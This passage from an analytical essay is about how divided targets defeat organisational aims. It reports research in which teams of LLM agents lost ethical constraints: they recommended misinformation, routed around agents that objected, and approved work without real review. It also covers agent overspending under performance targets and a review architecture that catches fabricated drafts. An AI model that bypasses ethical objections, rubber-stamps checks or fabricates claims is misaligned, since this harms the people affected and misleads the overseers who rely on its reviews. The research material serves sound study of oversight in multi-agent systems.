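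Excluding refusals may also have made the comparison less fair. If single agents refused mainly the worst requests, their remaining proposals would come from milder scenarios, on average, than the teams' did. Some of the 2.27 points could then be due to that difference. The human ratings have the same weakness, although the gap there hardly changed without refusals (0.70 against 0.38).

### How the teams lost their constraints

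Shen and colleagues infer two main causes from the transcripts. One is that a constraint can be lost when a task is split into smaller jobs and none of them includes it. The news task is a clear example because the researchers published the formulas that a single agent and a team used to rank articles.

The specification required at least five million views from the 50 articles, with misinformation in less than 5% of them, so at most two could contain it. The researchers had assigned the view counts and given false articles more views on average. The single agent multiplied each article's expected engagement by (1 − 0.7 × its risk of being misinformation), so a risky article lost most of its score. The team added 0.7 × the misinformation score to 0.3 × the program's confidence in its assessment. Both programs then recommended the articles with the highest final scores. The figures for the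 two articles below are invented.

| | Accurate article | False article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected engagement | 60 | 100 |
| Misinformation score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Single agent's total | 55.8 | 37.0 |
| Team's total | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The single agent's program recommends the accurate article over the false one, while the team's does the opposite. In the actual run, 20% of the single agent's recommendations were misinformation, and they attracted 2.7 million views. The team's figures were 88% and 4.1 million. Neither met either requirement, but the team recommended 44 false articles, compared with the single agent's ten.

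The team's formula doesn't include engagement. The formula would make sense for a moderator who wanted to check the most suspicious articles first, and it attracted a large audience only because the researchers had made false articles popular. I think this run is therefore better described as a mistake than as a decision to put profit before honesty. A different agent had written the program's documentation, which said the system would minimise misinformation. Neither agent had seen the other's work, so neither noticed the contradiction.

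The approval step didn't reliably catch such mistakes. In one run, a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a method that maximised it. A second agent, which had written a more balanced method for its own part of the program, approved the work without mentioning the difference. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed, without checking whether it fitted their own work. Similarly, the theatre's departments all stayed within their own limits while the building exceeded its fire limit.

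The other cause is that objections often had no effect. In the consultancy, some agents considered the whole request and raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, carried on. These agents often ignored emails from those who objected, or stopped writing to them. The communication director then had to write the proposal mostly from the contributions of agents who had no objection.

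Suppose an agent working alone refuses a certain request 60% of the time, and any two agents in a team of six can produce the proposal. If each agent decides independently, the team fails to produce it only when at least five of the six refuse, which happens 23% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because copies of the same model would probably refuse the same requests. But a team that can work around objectors will still refuse less often than its members do alone.

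Shen and colleagues also suggest that agents trained to be helpful were too accommodating towards each other. When one agent proposed something unethical, others often added a warning or a compliance plan but left the proposal in place. A single agent given the same request was more likely to abandon the idea.

These explanations come from reading what the agents wrote. To confirm them, the researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by repeating the ethical constraint in every agent's instructions and measuring how much the gap shrank.

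### How far the result extends

The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
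| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | No significant change | +0.087 | No significant change |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, its single agents scored 0.213 higher on ethics than the older model's, but its teams improved by about as much, so the gap remained. Even in the consultancy task, where the gap nearly closed on average, a few Opus 4.5 teams wrote proposals with very low ethics scores in two scenarios, one about a car plant and the other about public opinion before an election. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 additional alignment training. They base this on the company's tests of the model's safety as an agent, especially in tasks involving email.

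Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. That isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, so its scores had less room to fall in a team. Teams of GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and single agents did better on business goals. The rubric also came from a document that OpenAI had not trained its models to follow. All the models in the study date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of any gap in the newest models.

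Reorganising the consultancy helped very little. The researchers created 90 versions of 3 to 16 agents, varying the roles, the hierarchy and who could email whom. They also told some of the agents to ignore ethics. The share of agents with ordinary instructions affected the results much more than the structure did. A larger share raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. For every mixed team, at least one team whose agents all had the same kind of instructions did at least as well on both scores. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics therefore damaged a team's ethics without a proportionate gain for the client.

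In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all had ethics scores of about 0.75 to 0.85, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent. Most of the drop therefore occurred between one agent and two. Shen and colleagues suggest two possible remedies: agents that monitor the others, and constraints that apply to the whole organisation.

Shen and colleagues define misalignment as a departure from what the aligned single agent does, so by that definition the single agent can never be too cautious. The sepsis results raise a question about this definition. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, and a quarter of the patients have sepsis. Single agents using Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that treated everyone by default. For 100 patients, this costs 800 units and misses no one with sepsis. A more selective program might treat 60 patients, including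 24 of the 25 with sepsis, at a cost of 520 units. The ethics score counts only the missed patient, but a hospital with too few beds might have good reason to prefer the selective program.

### Roles and targets

All of the agents in these experiments worked towards the same goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having a different role and having a different objective. In its example of a software team, the planner, executor and reviewer have different roles but no objectives of their own, since each exists only to help produce the code. The paper counts an agent as having its own objective if it can pursue that objective even when doing so conflicts with other agents' objectives or with the system as a whole.

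By that standard, the ordinary agents in Shen and colleagues' teams had roles rather than targets. The conflict between profit and ethics was part of the whole task, so a single agent faced it too. The study therefore shows how a team can lose a constraint while dividing up its work, which is one of the four routes to conflict described earlier, but not that agents can defeat an aim by each meeting a separate target.

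*EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in a simulated company, comes closer. One customer makes five complaints within twelve days, and several service agents handle them. An agent may pay up to $20 in compensation per complaint, but the customer's total for the quarter is also capped. Customer satisfaction is an official performance indicator for two of the five roles that can make payments. A large enough payment adds two points to the satisfaction score, which has a maximum of five. The minimum needed is between $10 and $15, depending on the complaint. Paying nothing subtracts one point. The agent sees the new score when it closes the complaint, so it can learn that paying improves the score.

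Suppose the quarterly limit were $60 and the agents paid $15 for each of five complaints. Every payment would be within the $20 allowance and would satisfy the customer, but the total would be $75. The agents could have avoided exceeding the limit by looking up the earlier payments. Whether they have met their targets "as intended" depends on whether the company made each agent responsible for the total or only for its own complaint. If only for its own complaint, nobody has done anything wrong and the fault lies in the combination of targets.

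*EAIR* counts a failure of interaction only if every payment was within the allowance and at least two agents made payments. This excludes cases in which one agent knowingly overspends. Investigators of real organisations often find it hard to rule out such cases. The design has two limitations. The satisfaction score depends entirely on money, so an agent gets no credit for a quick repair or a good explanation. The experiment compares mild with strong pressure to meet the indicator, but strong pressure combines tougher instructions, a warning on a dashboard and messages from a manager. If agents overspend more under strong pressure, the comparison can't show which of the three was responsible.

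### The beer distribution game

Researchers who study interacting agents often use the beer distribution game, an exercise that came out of Jay Forrester's work at MIT in the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each player orders beer from the next one up and has to wait for it to arrive. Storing stock and running out of it both cost money. In the usual version, only the retailer sees what customers buy.

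Small changes in customer demand tend to cause much larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. John Sterman reproduced these swings with human players in a controlled experiment in 1989. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed the usual business causes. Their players knew how customer demand varied, prices stayed constant, nobody had to order in batches, and the factory never had to ration its beer. The bullwhip effect still occurred, and Croson and Donohue attributed it partly to players failing to count all the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

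Suppose a wholesaler is ten crates of beer short, and deliveries take three weeks. If it keeps track of outstanding orders, it asks for ten extra crates once. If it looks only at its shelves, it asks for ten extra in each of the three weeks before the first delivery arrives, and ends up with 30 crates to fill a gap of ten. The distributor sees three weeks of unusually high orders and may make the same mistake on a larger scale. When the wholesaler later cuts its orders to get rid of the surplus, the distributor is left with unwanted beer.

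According to the same review of earlier work, agents based on language models also fail to count outstanding orders fully, which contributes to the bullwhip effect. Agents that negotiate with each other can reduce it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that the swings also became smaller, but did not disappear, when Croson and Donohue let human players see each other's stock.

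Whether the game is evidence about conflicting targets depends on the version. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), the four players share the goal of minimising the cost of the whole chain. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), each player tries to minimise its own costs. If large swings occur when everybody shares a goal, conflicting targets can't be the cause. The wholesaler in the example harms itself as well as the distributor, so better targets alone would not stop it from ordering too much. The game is closer to Forrester's model of a growing manufacturer, in which departments with incomplete information keep reacting to each other's delayed decisions.

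To measure the effect of targets, researchers would have to run both versions with the same agents and compare total costs. They would also need many runs. The typhoon paper cites a study in which language models' orders varied widely when researchers repeated the same game. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which puts a separate agent in charge of each company in a supply chain, found that results varied enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model was better. Software faults had also changed its measurements, and at first nobody noticed. A few runs in which agents with separate targets did badly would therefore be weak evidence that the targets were the cause.

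### Agents inside one organisation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, has published two analyses of the risks from teams of agents, written as guides for organisations and policymakers. They draw on existing research and reasoning, and don't measure how often the failures they describe occur.

The first, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers agents that all belong to one organisation. Its central claim is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It lists six ways in which such a system can fail:

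- One agent's errors spread to others.
- Messages are misunderstood or lose information.
- Agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses.
- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent misjudges what others know or want.
- Agents pursue objectives that are reasonable individually but produce a poor result together.

Shen and colleagues' transcripts contain plausible examples of several of these, including lost information and reviewers who approved work that contradicted their own. Only the last item describes a conflict between targets. Reid and colleagues call this "mixed motive dynamics" and argue that it can happen even when one organisation controls all the agents.

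Their account of how firms adopt agents makes this plausible. Business units tend to automate their own work independently, and their agents then have to work with each other. When a company hires someone, for example, a personnel agent may have to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that arranges pay. Suppose the personnel department tells its agent to get new employees started within a week, while the IT department tells its agent to complete a three-week security check before opening any account. Both agents can meet their targets while every new employee spends two weeks on full pay without being able to log in. Replacing the departments' staff with software preserves the conflict between their targets, and may also remove the people who would have noticed the problem and contacted each other.

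Anthropic warns of a related possibility, that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into unwanted results on a much larger scale.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the institute's second analysis, distinguishes three cases by who governs the agents. One organisation may control every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the second case, misaligned incentives between organisations create new failures, and no participant can change the whole system alone. A firm whose departments run their own agents can have similarly misaligned incentives, but it still controls every agent. Its managers can change both the personnel agent's deadline and the IT agent's security rule, provided that somebody looks at the two together.

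Dilla and colleagues' experiment with business students, which gave half the pairs shared incentives and half conflicting ones, is still the best available model for testing how much harm such conflicts do. Published experiments that make the same comparison with language-model agents are hard to find. The measured evidence that dividing work among agents can defeat an aim therefore comes mostly from teams with a shared goal. The argument that conflicting targets can also defeat an aim still rests largely on analysis and on evidence from people.

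## Ways of setting targets so that they do not defeat the aim

Managers with two conflicting targets could abolish both. Whether that would be wise depends on how much good targets do in general, which management researchers argued about fiercely in 2009.

### Whether to set targets at all

Hundreds of experiments have found that people given a specific, challenging goal perform better than people told only to do their best. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are the best-known advocates of such goals. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accepted the finding but argued that managers use goals far too freely. In their view, the side effects include cheating, excessive risk-taking, less cooperation, and neglect of whatever the goal leaves out.

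In the early 1990s the American retailer Sears told its car-repair staff to bring in $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The energy company Enron rewarded executives for revenue when it needed profit. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Managers in a hurry signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the car could catch fire in a collision. The Sears staff gamed their target, Enron used a poor proxy, and Ford's targets left out safety, so none of these cases is mainly a conflict between targets.

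Ordóñez and colleagues also cited a 1990 experiment in which Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph that contained both grammar and content errors. Students who were doing their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students whose goal covered only one. In a 2004 experiment they cited, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially if they had narrowly missed it.

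In *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), Locke and Latham objected that this case rested largely on anecdotes. They accepted the result about misreporting but asked, "is this a typical finding?" In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues conceded that it wasn't, but replied that few studies of goals had given anyone a chance to cheat. They compared their anecdotes to the first reports of heart attacks among patients taking the arthritis drug Vioxx, which proved nothing but deserved investigation. Latham and Locke then discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting in *Science and Ethics* (2009).

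Each side identified a real weakness in the other's evidence. Stories of failed goals can't show how often goals fail, for the same reason that the cobra story can't. But an experiment with one simple task and no way to cheat can't detect most of the harms that Ordóñez and colleagues describe. In their own 2006 summary of the research, Locke and Latham predict better results from harder goals only if a person is committed, able, and "does not have conflicting goals". The last condition concerns one person's goals, but it excludes much the same problem as the table-maker's.

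Ordóñez and colleagues claimed too much in their first paper, which said that the damage from goal setting outweighs the benefits in many situations. In their reply, they admitted that they could not yet say when managers should use goals and when to abandon them. In *How should we be using goals* (Eller College of Management, 2018), Ordóñez still compared goals to a powerful drug, but said that study after study had shown their benefits and that she used them herself to finish a mile-long swim.

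Later evidence supports part of each side's case. The English emergency target seems to have saved lives despite the gaming, but in an experiment in Chinese factories, a bonus for quantity made quality much worse. If both results are right, abolishing targets would lose their benefits, and it makes more sense to look for ways to reduce the harm.

### Weaker incentives

Managers can keep a target but attach a smaller reward to it, which can help when targets compete for people's time and attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard account of why this can work in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, rewarding the measured part makes people work harder but also draws their effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Its critics feared that teachers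 would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed wage.

In an invented example, a builder is fitting a kitchen. The owner can measure the builder's progress but not how careful the work is. If the builder spends c hours on careful work and s hours on finishing quickly, the kitchen is worth 20 × c × s pounds. The builder likes the work enough to put in 40 hours for a fixed fee, and is happy to divide them between the two as the owner asks.

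| Payment | Hours on care | Hours on speed | Value of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 20 | 20 | £8,000 |
| Fixed fee and a bonus for speed | 0 | 50 | £0 |

The bonus for speed makes the builder work ten hours longer and ruins the kitchen. Even a tiny bonus would ruin it, because an hour of fast work is no more tiring than an hour of careful work, and only the fast work earns extra.

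Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best under three conditions, all of which hold here. The unmeasured work is essential, the worker finds effort on either task equally burdensome, and the worker does something useful without a bonus. If each hour of either kind of work instead added £100 to the kitchen's value, the bonus would raise that value from £4,000 to £5,000. If the builder did nothing without a bonus, the fixed fee would produce no kitchen. And if careful work made fast work easier, perhaps because accurate measuring saves refitting, a bonus for speed might encourage care as well. In general, the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the less an employer should reward the one that is easy to measure.

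Real contracts fit the theory fairly well. Commercial building contracts often reward timely completion, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays can be miserable for the owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners change their minds so often that a deadline would soon be void.

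In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the central prediction on 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The firms inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace a faulty item to the person who made it. The researchers offered quantity bonuses worth about 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded its maker.

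| Change under the bonus | Output | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Workers on a flat wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Workers already on piece rates | +3.7% | No significant change |

The workers on piece rates already earned more for making more, so they probably had little room to speed up. This doesn't show that piece rates are harmless, because according to the theory, these workers would have become less careful when the piece rate began, before the secret inspections started. The version Hong and colleagues published in 2018 also found a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

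How much a 72% rise in defects matters depends on how many defects there were before and what each one cost. Suppose a worker made 100 items before the bonus, one of them faulty. With the bonus, the worker would make 116, two of them faulty. The extra output might be worth the extra faulty item to a firm selling cheap clocks, but it should not be to a firm selling fire alarms. Hong and colleagues didn't examine whether the bonus was profitable.

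The main drawback of weaker incentives is that people put less effort into whatever the target measures. The workers on flat wages had been producing far less than they could, and ambulance services in Wales missed their eight-minute target by a wide margin when missing it had few consequences. Employers may be able to get some of that effort without paying for it. In the Chinese factories, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised output by 9%.

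### More measures

If a target makes people neglect something, managers can measure that as well. For example, they can pair a target for output with a count of defects. Paired measures address cases in which people meet a target by letting something unmeasured get worse.

The evidence for pairing a target with a simple check on quality is encouraging. Hong and colleagues report that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality in an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, where management could observe the quality of the work. At a company that installed car windscreens, workers earned a piece rate but had to replace any faulty installation at their own expense. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its reviewers to meet a deadline, they worked faster and gave the editor equally good recommendations. Their reports to authors, the part of their work they did anonymously, became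 slightly shorter.

A pair of targets can still fail if both are very demanding. Ordóñez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Withholding the bonus when quality falls below a minimum, however high the output, would prevent this if quality can be measured well enough.

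The best-known system with many measures is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor, and David Norton, a consultant, introduced to managers. In *Balanced Scorecard*, Kaplan and Norton (1992) pointed out that financial figures show the results of past actions. They added measures of customer satisfaction, internal processes, and innovation and improvement, which they regarded as the causes of future financial results. They compared the scorecard to the dials in an aeroplane cockpit.

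The comparison also suggests how a scorecard can go wrong. A pilot reads all the dials and flies one aeroplane. If the airline gave each dial to a different crew member and paid a bonus for keeping it high, the crew would soon fight over the controls. A company does something similar if it makes each of the four parts of its scorecard a separate department's target.

It therefore matters who receives a new measure. The table-maker could make a warehouse manager responsible for cutting the £12,000 storage bill, but the manager could only do this by refusing tables, which the workshop would then have nowhere to put. If the firm charged the bill to the workshop instead, the workshop would give up its long production runs, which save only £4,000, and profit would be £5,000 higher than before either department changed anything. If it charged the bill to sales, sales would stop offering a choice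 of delivery date, and profit would be £4,000 higher. Either option would avoid the £3,000 loss, and the firm would only have to add a cost to one department's existing target.

Organisations find it easier to add measures than to remove them. Van de Poll's *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* argues that they respond to quality problems with quality controls and to unclear performance with more metrics, and that each addition tends to increase internal conflict because the old measures remain. Part of that increase may be conflict that already existed but wasn't measured. Suppose a firm measures costs but not safety, and a practice improves costs by 3 and worsens safety by 2. Its conflict score is 0 until the firm starts measuring safety, when it becomes 0.8, although the practice is as dangerous as before. The real danger comes when the firm puts one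 person in charge of costs and another in charge of safety, and gives neither a way to settle their disagreements.

Even one manager with the whole scorecard has to decide how much customer satisfaction is worth in money, which is Jensen's objection to multiple goals. One answer is to combine the measures into a single score. Rogge, in a working paper for Harvard's Kennedy School, replies to the demand for such a score that there is no purely technical "maximal" allocation that is free of politics and ethics. Both objections can be right, because a manager needs some way to choose, and with a formula somebody still has to make that judgement earlier, when setting the weights.

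### Shared targets

Another remedy is to judge every unit by the shared result. A department then gains nothing by moving its costs to another, and has a reason to consider how others will react to its decisions. Ordóñez and colleagues recommend considering team goals wherever cooperation is essential. In Dilla and colleagues' experiment, pairs of students who shared the profit and could communicate came close to the best possible result.

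Those students each kept half of whatever they earned together. In a larger group each person's share is smaller, which leads to free riding, where people leave the work to others and still collect part of the reward. Suppose 20 workers divide a bonus equal to 20% of any extra profit. One of them could spend a free afternoon repairing a machine, which would add £1,000 to the firm's profit. The bonus would grow by £200 but the worker's share by only £10, and most people would not give up an afternoon for that.

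Difference rewards avoid free riding where someone can estimate them. Even without them, free riding is rarely complete, because people usually do some work for its own sake, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume.

Adding bonuses for good individual projects to a team target may draw effort away from the shared work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that this will happen if people divide their time between their own projects and a team's, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the team. A firm that wants cooperation may therefore have to weaken individual incentives as well as add a common one.

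Free riding is less of a problem in teams of AI agents than in teams of people, because developers can give each of 20 agents the whole team's score, while 20 workers have to divide a bonus. The team's score is still a noisy measure of how well each agent did.

### Changing who decides what

If one manager in Ackoff's department store had set both price and stock and answered for profit, there would have been no other manager to react to. Giving closely linked decisions to one person keeps their effects on each other within one department, but it can't remove every boundary between departments. If the store gave furniture to one manager and clothing to another, the two might still compete for floor space.

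In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should instead divide work by how easy it is to measure, putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. The employer should then offer strong rewards only for the first job. For example, one teacher might teach the basic skills that appear in tests while another teaches higher-level thinking. Rewarding the first teacher for test scores would not lead them to neglect higher-level thinking, because the second teacher covers it.

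Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out any benefit from having the same person do two connected tasks, and it assumes that the employer can divide the work freely. Sometimes the work can't be divided. Speed and care, for example, can't be assigned to different people, because a worker can always go faster by paying less attention to detail. In other cases, dividing the work may create a new conflict. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that separating a machine's maintenance from its use can reduce the neglect caused by piece rates. But an operator who is paid for output and never does the repairs has a good reason to run the machine too hard and leave the damage to the maintenance department.

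Ownership can give the person running a business a reason to protect its long-term value as well as raise short-term sales. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote their paper, fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee typically kept at least 90% of sales revenue, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant usually got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to the franchisee's stake in the restaurant's long-term value, which gives the franchisee a reason not to damage it for the sake of this month's sales. The pattern fits their theory, though franchisees and salaried managers may differ in other ways.

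When a target fails because no unit was given a certain constraint, managers can write that constraint into every unit's instructions. This works best for constraints that each unit can satisfy alone. If every agent in Shen and colleagues' news team had been told that the program must avoid misinformation, the one that wrote the ranking formula might have detected its mistake, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

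A limit on a total is harder to pass down. Telling each department of the theatre that the building holds 300 people won't prevent overcrowding if none of them knows how many the others have invited. Giving each department a fixed share would, but the box office would then have to turn people away on a night when the restaurant was empty. A shared booking system that counts everyone would avoid wasting those places. The customer-service agents in *EAIR* needed a similar system to check the customer's quarterly total before allowing another payment.

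Written constraints also fail when people have strong reasons to ignore them. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, Ford required safety checks on the Pinto, but managers signed for checks that nobody had done. A constraint needs somebody who can delay the work without losing a bonus.

### Reviewing the whole result

A reviewer who sees the finished work can catch problems that nobody anticipated when setting the targets, including lost constraints and costs that one unit moved to another. But the reviewer has to check the whole result against the overall aim, and reviewers in the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied tended not to do this.

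In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) makes the ambitious claim that a more structured kind of review could make teams of AI agents reliable even if the individual agents are not. Waites argues that human institutions don't rely on everybody being trustworthy. They separate duties, have people check each other's work and limit who can see what, and teams of AI agents could do the same.

He built a system for writing documents, with three main roles. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with those sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which scores it from 0 to 100 for argument and clarity. The software gives the Critic no way to retrieve the sources, because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to explain it. A draft that scores below 85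 goes back to the Composer with comments.

With this design, unlike a weighted average, elegant writing can't make up for an invented fact. Waites ran 474 small projects with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in early 2026, and 69% were completed. The Corroborator labelled 52% of 733 documents "fabricated", meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts, which Waites also reports as a 79% improvement in quality. Projects took an average of 4.3 rounds.

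There was no comparison group. Waites acknowledges this and proposes two comparisons for later work: a single agent that does all the writing and checking, and a team whose members are told not to look at certain documents but could. Until somebody runs these comparisons, the results can't show that separating the roles improved the documents.

The figures are also weaker evidence than they look. The 79% improvement is based on scores from the system's own Critic, and the system stops revising once the Critic gives a draft 85 or above. Suppose the Critic gave random scores, evenly spread between 40 and 100, to drafts that never changed. The first score would average 70 and the last 92.5, an apparent gain of 22.5 points after an average of four rounds. Waites's drafts did change, and nothing suggests that the scores were random. But because a gain of this size could appear without any improvement,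 confirming a real one would require someone outside the system to judge the first and last drafts without knowing which was which.

Nobody outside the system systematically checked the Corroborator's verdicts either. Waites argues that the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents shows that it was discriminating, but tossing a coin would also produce an even split. The Corroborator once rejected six drafts in a row that described the system itself. Waites considers these rejections correct because the documentation did not support the claims, even where the features existed, so a claim marked "fabricated" may still be true.

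In his most interesting case, the Composer had to summarise the themes of a literature review from only a list of search results, which it could not do honestly. Its first draft invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected it. The second pointed out the problem but contained nothing to assess. The third only listed the papers, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and the draft scored 85. A fifth draft, which revised this refusal, scored 92.

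Waites says nobody had instructed or individually rewarded this progress towards refusal. But the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and all the agents were told to admit uncertainty instead of making things up. The Critic's scores also favoured refusal, as Waites himself says. The design was still useful in that two separate checks blocked both the dishonest answer and the useless one until the system reported that the task was impossible. However, the Composer had been reading about institutional design while helping to write the paper, and Waites notes in the record of an early draft that the system itself asked to include such a case study. The case can't be used to estimate how often the design would work on an ordinary impossible task.

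Each of the two reviewing agents judged only part of the result. The Corroborator ignored how well a draft was written, and the Critic had no way to check whether it was true. Waites judged the whole result himself, and he directed the projects, corrected errors, settled disputes between agents and decided which findings mattered. The system's record therefore includes the work of an attentive person who could see everything.
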